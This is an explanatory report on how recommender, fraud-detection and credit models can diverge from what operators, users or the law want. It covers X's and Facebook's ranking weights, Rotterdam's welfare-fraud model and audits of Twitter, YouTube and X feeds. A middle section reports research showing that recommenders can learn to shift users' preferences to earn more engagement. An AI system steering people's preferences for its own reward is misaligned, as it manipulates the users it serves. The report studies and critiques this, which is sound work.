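# Alignment and interpretability in recommender, fraud detection and credit models

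## How these models work and what it means for them to misbehave

Recommender systems, fraud detection models and credit models are programs that turn records into scores. A recommender scores posts, videos or products, and the platform shows each user the items with the highest scores. A fraud model scores people, claims or payments by how closely they resemble past cases of fraud, and investigators check the highest-scoring ones first. A credit model scores loan applicants by how likely they are to default. In each case, engineers choose a measurable quantity to maximise or minimise, called the objective, and a training algorithm finds the scoring rules that do best on past data.

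Because nobody writes the rules by hand, a system can do well on its objective and still do something that is illegal or that its operator or users would reject. Alignment research addresses this problem, while interpretability research examines how a model gets from its inputs to its output. That is one way to find such behavior, though often not the quickest.

### From records to decisions

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) outlines the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the feed, a fast, rough search narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate, mostly by predicting what the user will do with it. A last step compares the top items with one another, for instance to stop one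 topic from filling the screen.

The social network X has published large parts of its code, so outsiders can study in some detail how it ranks posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the September 2025 version assembles the "For You" feed. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. For each post that passes the first filters, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the probability that the viewer will like, reply to or repost it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, which is then adjusted by multipliers. At the code's default settings, for example, the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56 percent of it.

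X released the code of a rewritten system in January 2026, the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported. X (2026) says the system still uses a weighted sum over 15 predicted actions, including blocks, mutes and reports, which count against a post. The company says it replaced all hand-made inputs to the ranking with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which predicts from the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

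A fraud model has a simpler output, a single number, and the organisation decides how high it must be before someone acts on it. The best documented case is a model that the city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data. The model took in 315 facts about each recipient, from age and neighbourhood to caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance, and gave a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year on average. With this kind of cut-off, a tenth of recipients count as high risk regardless of how much fraud there is.

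Credit models estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a fixed period. Lenders often pair this with an estimate of the loss given default, which is the share of the debt they will fail to recover if the borrower defaults. If a €10,000 loan has a 4 percent chance of default and the lender would lose half the money in a default, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5, or €200, and the interest has to cover it. At a 10 percent chance of default, the expected loss is €500, and the lender charges more or refuses the loan. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks also use these estimates to work out how much capital to hold. Errors therefore affect the bank's capital as well as the applicant.

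### Loss functions and boosted trees

A loss function gives each prediction a penalty based on how wrong it is, and the training algorithm looks for the model with the smallest total penalty. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, a common choice is the logistic loss, which equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This penalizes confident mistakes the most. When a borrower defaults, the penalty is 0.11 if the model had put the chance of default at 90 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent, and 2.30 at 10 percent.

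The loss function doesn't account for the consequences of errors unless someone adds them. The standard logistic loss penalises a false alarm exactly as much as an equally confident miss, although an unjustified home visit and an undetected overpayment are different kinds of harm.

Gradient-boosted trees are the most common models in finance. They made up 32 percent of the AI uses that 118 firms reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into groups and gives each group a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers.

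This made-up example uses the formulas in *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, a tutorial for the popular software library XGBoost. Ten past borrowers, four of whom defaulted, all start with a score of 0, which corresponds to a 50 percent chance of default. The first tree splits the borrowers by whether they missed a payment last year, then splits those who didn't by whether they have been in the same job for less than a year.

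| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Number from the tree | Chance of default now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 4 | 3 | +0.5 | 62% |
| No missed payment, under a year in the job | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| No missed payment, a year or more in the job | 4 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

The starting guess implied two defaults among the borrowers who missed a payment, but there were three. The difference, 1, is the numerator. The denominator is the sum of p(1 − p) over the group, where p is the current predicted chance of default, plus a penalty that shrinks the numbers for small groups. Here the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the penalty is also set to 1, so the result is 1/2. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts a score s into a probability.

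The second tree works on the errors that remain. It might split borrowers by how much they already owe and add 0.4 for the heavily indebted. Someone with a missed payment and large debts would then have a score of 0.9 and a 71 percent chance of default. The algorithm picks the questions, such as how long someone has been in a job, without a loan officer deciding which ones matter. It tries possible splits and keeps those that reduce the loss by more than a set amount.

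Anyone can read the tree above, but Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. Every score could therefore depend on up to 4,500 questions, and the effect of one answer depended on many others. Newer models don't use trees at all. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data and found the best average results with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, neural networks that other researchers had trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. The lender feeds in its past loans alongside the new applicants and gets predictions without training anything. The lead was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. Regulators and much of the industry still use plain logistic models, whose whole calculation fits on a page, as their reference point.

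### Whose intention counts

A model misbehaves only relative to someone's standard for how it should behave. That standard may come from the operator, the person affected or the law, and a complaint is hard to check unless the person making it specifies which. The people affected include more than the users. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the artists and authors who depend on a recommender for an audience, and the people an article is about.

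X's paid checkmark shows how far the parties can differ. Bekavac and Mayer found that code X released in 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. X evidently intended this, but a viewer who wants relevant posts has little reason to endorse it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that a post with bought reach is an advertisement, but that question remains open. The 2025 code no longer applies the explicit boosts, though the ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status as an input.

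In Rotterdam, the disputed inputs concerned language. A city that wants its investigators to find as much fraud as possible will keep any input that helps predict it, including how well someone speaks Dutch. A recipient who has declared everything correctly has reason to want to be left alone, since investigators on home visits reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination by origin, which would make the input unlawful however well it predicts fraud.

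Lenders face the same conflict over location. Studies reviewed by Baesens and colleagues found that defaults correlate across neighbourhoods, so an address can improve a lender's estimate. But an applicant with a clean record is then penalised for the neighbours' defaults. Where neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, using the address may also disadvantage a protected group. Baesens and colleagues read European and Basel rules as requiring lenders to show that their models are free of such bias.

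### Three ways to go wrong

Sometimes the objective is wrong. A recommender trained on clicks may predict clicks very well, but clicks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Using them assumes that behaviour reveals what people want, which *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls a useful but imperfect assumption. Stray and colleagues add that proxies tend to get worse once important decisions depend on them, as when teachers teach to the test. Credit models have a milder version of the problem. A model that minimises errors in predicting default treats small and large loans alike, but the lender cares about money, so some researchers train credit models on profit or cost instead.

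In other cases the objective is sound but the training data don't match it. Rotterdam wanted to predict fraud, but its training data held only people the city had already investigated, and the label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. The model could therefore learn only which of the people picked by earlier investigators turned out to have broken a rule. Similarly, lenders never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Outcomes that exist only for the cases someone chose to pursue are called selective labels, and collecting more of them in the same way does not help.

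A model can also pass its tests and then behave differently in use, for example when the economy or the applicants change. Rotterdam's training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients as a whole, and people in the data tended to get higher scores than the real welfare population did. Recommenders have the further problem that their training data come from users who were reacting to an older version of the system. A recommender's behavior also depends on its settings. X sets many values outside the code while the system runs, and these can differ between groups of users in an experiment.

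These failures can look identical from outside. For example, a fraud model might flag migrants too often for several reasons. The label may count paperwork errors, which are more common among people who struggle with the language of the forms. Past investigators may have scrutinized migrants more closely, or the city's population may have changed since the training data ended. Changing the label would help in the first case but do very little in the others.

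### Looking inside and checking outcomes

An outcome audit compares a system's decisions or errors across groups or conditions without examining the model's internals. The auditor might compare the shares of men and women who score above a fraud threshold, or set up fake accounts and record what a feed shows them. These audits can establish a gap even when the operator refuses to cooperate. Bekavac and Mayer object that they show how a system behaves but not why, which makes it hard to say what should change.

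Other methods need access to the model or its workings. The most direct is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read the whole calculation. Amsterdam tried this for welfare applications with an explainable boosting machine, which the city designed to replicate its staff's first screening, according to Lighthouse Reports. For models that nobody can read, feature attribution divides a single output among the inputs that produced it. The usual version, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81 percent of firms using AI used some explanation method, and 64 percent used Shapley values.

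A rescoring test changes one input for everybody and runs the model again. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of Rotterdam's data, set every person to male in one and to female in the other, and compared the scores. Because everything else stays the same, rescoring separates the effect of gender from the effects of correlated inputs such as age, which a plain comparison of men and women cannot do. The test's weakness is that it also holds proxies fixed. If neighbourhood stands in for ethnicity, changing the language input leaves neighbourhood untouched, and the test understates how differently the model treats ethnic groups in practice.

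With neural networks, researchers can also study the internal representations, which are the long lists of numbers the network computes between input and output. Stray and colleagues mention a YouTube model that keeps a running record of the user's state in this form, and they say the record is challenging to interpret.

Auditors rarely read source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one that had done so, and that one did not concern a recommender. Their own audit of X's code shows part of the reason. The repository runs to about 615,000 lines, and at 13 points they could not trace it further because the running code depends on something X did not release. One of the missing pieces is the set of 30 weights for the predicted actions, which are all zero in the public code.

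### What counts as a real catch

A method can do well on benchmark data without ever finding a problem in a working system. It counts as having caught real misalignment in production only if it meets three conditions. First, the version examined must have made decisions about real people or real feeds, even if the operator has since withdrawn it. Second, someone must have measured the gap between the system's behavior and a named standard, whether the operator's, the affected person's or the law's. Third, the method must have revealed that gap, rather than illustrated one that people had already found by other means.

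These conditions exclude much useful work. The audit of X's code does not meet them because Bekavac and Mayer say they cannot tell which parts of the code are active or how any of them affects users. They found mechanisms worth investigating but measured no gap. Rotterdam is a borderline case. The model had selected thousands of people for investigation, and Dutch equal treatment law supplied a standard. But the city says it had already suspended the model because internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. If so, those assessments found the bias first, and the rescoring test added the narrower finding that gender itself, and not only the circumstances that go with it, changed a person's score.

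## Why engagement is an imperfect measure of what users want

A platform can't observe which posts a user will be glad to have seen, so it predicts engagement instead, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. The gap between engagement and what users want is easiest to study in recommenders, because one platform has published the numbers it uses to rank posts.

### The ranking formula

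X's weighted sum of predicted actions is typical of feeds that rank by engagement. Written out, with P for the predicted probability of an action and w for its weight, it is:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Here w(report) is negative. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights and so decides how much a reply counts compared with a like.

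Twitter, as X was then called, released its weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this a first for a major social media platform. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply initially counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet. The company soon halved the weight for replies. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

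The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited had zeros in place of the weights. X included the weights in an August 2026 release, the technology site Slashdot reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other.

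In a made-up example with two posts, the model gives a holiday photo a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. It gives a provocative opinion a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. The like weight is 0.5 throughout.

| Reply weight | Photo | Opinion | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (X in August 2026) | 0.150 | 0.120 | Photo |
| 13.5 (Twitter in 2023, revised) | 0.235 | 0.290 | Opinion |
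| 20 (X in August 2026, mutual follows) | 0.300 | 0.420 | Opinion |

The order flips at a reply weight of 8. On these figures, and with the same predictions, X would show the photo first if both authors were strangers to the user and the opinion first if both were mutual follows.

Negative weights can outweigh all of this. In August, X's weight for a tap on "not interested" was −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code by X user Peter Mick in December 2026. At that weight, a predicted 0.5 percent chance of a tap lowers a post's score by 0.216, which is more than either post earns at a reply weight of 5. By December the weight was −55.72.

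The formula uses the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports. That chance is usually tiny, and rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all. The widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, therefore misreads these figures.

Some actions are worse evidence of what people want than others. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long someone lingers over a post, since people stare at things they would never share. The 2026 formula does count lingering. It adds 0.004 for each predicted second, so about two predicted minutes count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

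Engagement also depends on what the system put at the top. In the MusicLab experiment, which *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recounts, participants judged songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which songs did so varied between identical runs, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success. In such a setting, downloads partly measure the effect of the platform's own ranking rather than users' preferences.

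### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cared only about its users could go wrong by judging what they want from what they do. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

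Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. That is a value judgment someone could reject. The user goes through a stream of items. Each item has an average value v to the reflective self, and consuming it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item the reflective self wants to continue with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.

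The impulsive self gets in the way. With probability p, an item hooks it and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. After the reflective self has had enough, the user carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, gaining nothing and losing W on each. So the expected totals are:

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

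If welfare would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app and both totals are zero. In the next table, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the content gets steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement can double while a user's welfare falls, and then the user quits without warning. A team tracking session length would see only improvement until then.

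If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.95, the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The user again views 20 items on average, but welfare is 20. This platform therefore has the same average session length as the one whose users gain nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and welfare can peak at different content for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of tutorials when a short one would be enough. With W still at 1 and no moreishness, two videos worth 6 each give a welfare of 10, while ten videos worth 1.5 each give 5.

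In the same model, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Welfare can also rise with moreishness, up to a point, because gripping content is often better content. Suppose v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q = 0.9 as before. Welfare then rises until p reaches about 0.68 and falls after that, reaching zero at about 0.95, where engagement peaks.

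All this is theory and assumes that users can forecast how much they will get out of a visit, but it matches how people describe their feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered their feeds by values they chose, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

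### What it costs to retrain a feed

Users who dislike their feed might be able to teach it better by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this requires. In this model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, but their impulsive self decides how long to stay. One kind of item is tempting and holds everyone longer, while the other is more rewarding for some users. For example, someone may want calm music for work but linger over a favourite singer.

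The platform maximises time spent and guesses each user's type from what they open. To correct a wrong guess, the user has to refuse the tempting items. That is costly, because those items are still worth something and the better ones arrive only later. When enough other users like the tempting content for the platform to favour it by default, refusing pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

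horizon > r(good) / (r(good) − r(tempting))

Here r is the reward from one item, and the horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations the user takes into account. If a good item is worth 10 and a tempting one 8, the user must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the tempting one is worth 9, the user must look more than 10 ahead. The closer the two are in value, the further ahead the user must look. A user with a shorter horizon keeps opening the tempting items, and the platform keeps recommending them.

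A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier, because it lets users show what they want without giving up the content. Suppose users spend twice as long on tempting items as on good ones, the rewards are 10 and 8, and pressing the button lowers the user's reward by 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. X's "not interested" option is roughly this kind of button, and its large negative weight suggests that pressing it could matter. But Shirali assumes that the platform already knows how every type of user behaves and that users know what each item is worth to them. Neither is true of real feeds, so the horizons are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating users' effort.

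### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result but to find that time more valuable. The company was therefore looking for a better proxy for what users value than time spent.

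Most of what outsiders know about the result comes from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the press. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the weights in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* A like counted for 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or reshare for 30. Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected.

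Arguments produce a lot of comments. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team told the company that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

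To fix this, staff proposed removing the part of the score that rewarded posts the model expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did so for civic and health topics in 2020. By then, staff were defending meaningful social interactions, a proxy, as if it were the goal. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change more broadly if it meant a material loss of these interactions.

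The angry-face emoji provides clearer evidence, because Facebook changed its weight separately. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, that Facebook began counting the emoji as five likes in 2017, reduced its weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site stayed the same.

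Facebook disputed the broader account, saying it had based the 2018 change on research showing that people benefit more from interacting with friends than from passive scrolling. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. Facebook also pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed.

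That last point is fair, but it doesn't rebut what the documents show, which is that some publishers and parties adapted to the weights in ways Facebook's own staff considered harmful. The documents don't show that a ranking change divided a country. The evidence that publishers and parties adapted is also uneven. The Polish figure is one party's estimate, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own tone. In August 2021 Facebook said it would give less emphasis to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

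X appears to be dealing with the same incentive. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and says it gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this in the ranking code was on.

### When recommendations change what people want

People's tastes depend partly on what they have been watching. A recommender can therefore raise engagement either by finding posts that suit a user's current tastes or by changing those tastes so that the user is easier to please.

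Whether a recommender gets more clicks by changing users' habits depends on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose a reader clicks on varied news in 30 percent of visits, and on outrage in 20 percent of the first five visits but 60 percent after that, once it has become a habit. Over five visits, news brings an expected 1.5 clicks and outrage brings 1. Over 20 visits, news brings 6 and outrage brings 10. A system that maximises the next click therefore shows news, while one that maximises clicks over 20 visits shows outrage and builds the habit. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever gets more clicks.

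David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the incentive can also affect systems meant to consider only the next step. They built a test in which the action with the highest immediate reward makes the following round worse. A short-sighted learner should always choose that action. But when they added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the learners with the best results, some learners began to give up immediate reward to improve later rounds. In a toy model of content recommendation, systems trained with strong versions of this loop performed better, partly by changing the simulated users. The effect disappeared in the tests when learners were moved between environments during training, so that none benefited from changes it had caused.

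In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained a model on records of user behaviour to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They compared the predicted change with a baseline, such as how preferences would drift without the system's influence, and penalised recommenders that shifted preferences too far from it. In simulation, recommenders trained over long horizons without the penalty pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalised ones largely avoided this and still produced engagement.

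Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. What people read and watch changes them, often in ways they later welcome, so any feed will change its users. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and who that should be is not a mathematical question.

Both groups worked with simulated users, and neither showed that a real platform gains engagement by shifting preferences. The nearest field evidence is an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). It suggests that switching on the "For You" feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persisted after users returned to the chronological feed. So a feed can probably change people, but this doesn't establish that the change made them more profitable or that the ranking favoured it for that reason. X's published formula predicts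 actions on one post at a time, so it doesn't directly reward planning ahead. But platforms choose weights by running experiments and keeping the settings that perform best. If they judge those experiments on activity over weeks or months, the process resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, which so far is only a reason to investigate.

### The case for engagement

One defence of engagement is that it predicts whether people come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues from industry and academia, found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who returns month after month has judged the visits worthwhile.

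The model also shows a limit of that argument, since the user returns whenever welfare is above zero. In the earlier table, someone viewing 19 items for a welfare of 1 keeps coming back, just like someone viewing 10 for a welfare of 10. Retention shows that a feed is better for the user than staying away, but a much better feed might have been possible.

Defenders can also say that the critics are attacking an outdated system. Large platforms rarely rank by clicks alone. Besides using negative weights, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and, as JOPR notes, has a place for a survey in the feed. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos and trains a model to predict the answers of people who weren't asked. Cunningham and colleagues found that adding quality signals and surveys can raise retention further, which gives companies a commercial reason to use them. Still, surveys produce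 far less data than clicks, and a platform that predicts the missing answers from behaviour still relies partly on behaviour to infer what users want.

Stated preferences may not deserve more trust than engagement. People describing an ideal feed may describe the person they would like to be. Some of the young adults in the news study were thinking about what other people ought to see, which is a reasonable civic view but doesn't show what they want themselves. A feed built entirely on stated values might also do little more than repeat those values back to users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* by Stray and colleagues treats this as a problem of many values, such as usefulness, well-being and user control, which different groups will weigh differently. On that view, surveys are another imperfect measurement, useful because their errors differ from those of clicks.

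The most serious objection to engagement ranking is that it may harm users. Early advocates of aligning recommenders conceded that the causal evidence was weak, and Stray and colleagues still list measuring the causal effects of recommenders as an open problem. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* blames engagement ranking for rising distress among teenagers, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy and in some cases happier. But they gave up the whole product, including contact with friends, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the ranking.

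## What audits of recommender systems have found

An audit of a feed has to compare what people saw or did with what would have happened under a different ranking. The same person can't come to both feeds fresh, so auditors compare against a second account, a second group of people, or a list of the posts another ranking would have picked. Which of these they can use depends on their access to the platform.

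### Four kinds of access

Auditors can use automated test accounts, or bots, without the company's help. They program each account to watch or click by some rule and record what the platform recommends next. If two accounts differ only in their behaviour, any difference in their recommendations is due to that behaviour or to chance. But bots can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions, and a rule such as "always click the first suggestion" may not describe any real viewer.

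Donated data come from people who let researchers or a survey company record what they view. These records show real behaviour over months, but they usually include only what people clicked, not what the platform recommended. Someone who watches more and more extreme videos may therefore be following the recommendations or ignoring them.

A browser extension can save the feed as it appears on screen, including posts the user scrolls past, and can also reorder it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to rerank posts on X for ten days in an experiment with 1,256 people. If users are randomly assigned to have their feeds changed or not, researchers can estimate the causal effect without the platform's cooperation. The drawbacks are that such extensions typically run on desktop computers and that the people who install them are volunteers.

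In a platform-run experiment, the company changes the ranking for a random group of users and logs what they do on both phones and computers. This is the best design for establishing cause, but researchers depend on the company to provide the data and to keep the rest of the system unchanged while they measure. EU rules on data access may reduce that dependence.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

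*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

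Both lists belong to the same person at the same time, so the differences between them come from the ranking. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would typically move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Effect |
|---|---|
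| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The last two rows measure the ranking against a standard that users set themselves. By that standard, it did slightly better than a chronological list overall but worse on political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so a team tracking usage would have considered the ranking a success. The gap on political tweets is modest, but the audit measured it in a live system.

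Milli and colleagues also took each person's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It was less hostile to the reader's own side but about as hostile to opponents, so it would not satisfy someone mainly worried about polarisation either.

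The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Their politics could also have affected how they judged tweets, but labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results. A harder problem is that people often follow accounts because the algorithm once showed them those accounts. The chronological list therefore already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, so the comparison may understate its total effect.

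### YouTube and far-right viewers

Critics have long suspected that YouTube leads viewers step by step towards extreme videos. In earlier audits, bots that blindly followed the recommendations ended up watching politically slanted videos, while panels of real viewers showed no average drift towards radical content. Neither finding shows whether the recommender or the viewer is responsible for what gets watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that the test is whether a viewer who follows the recommendations watches more partisan videos than they otherwise would have.

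For this comparison, the researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 came from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same record for all four. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The second always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

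On average, the three bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists. For the others, it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Twenty such videos would add half to three quarters of a standard deviation to the difference.

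In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching a centrist's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage still showed a few after 90, and it adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

These results apply only to recent versions of YouTube. In 2019 the company changed its algorithm and said this had cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent, and outsiders can't rebuild the earlier system to test it. The bots also went through months of viewing in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the human path in the comparison as a record of the person's preferences, but people chose those videos with YouTube's suggestions on the screen, and the suggestions may have shaped some people's tastes. Still, the bots that only followed suggestions did not end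 up with more partisan videos, which is evidence that the suggestions were not pushing these viewers toward more extreme content.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed changes people's minds, which an audit using bots can't do. The experiment needed nothing from the company because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one in 2023. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each one a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

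Switching on the recommender moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

Switching it off had no detectable effect on the same index. That comparison included about 3,760 people and the other about 1,200, so a small sample can't explain the result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other.

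An extension saved the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

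Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm gave conservative posts a much larger boost. Among people whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7 percent of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. By then, even the chronological feeds of those who had switched contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they added while it was on, which would explain why turning it off changes so little.

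Differences between users could also explain the result. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make these users react differently. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test that reliably.

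The experiment also doesn't show that the shift breached anyone's standard. The researchers didn't ask users whether they would have agreed to the change, and X's management may not have objected to it.

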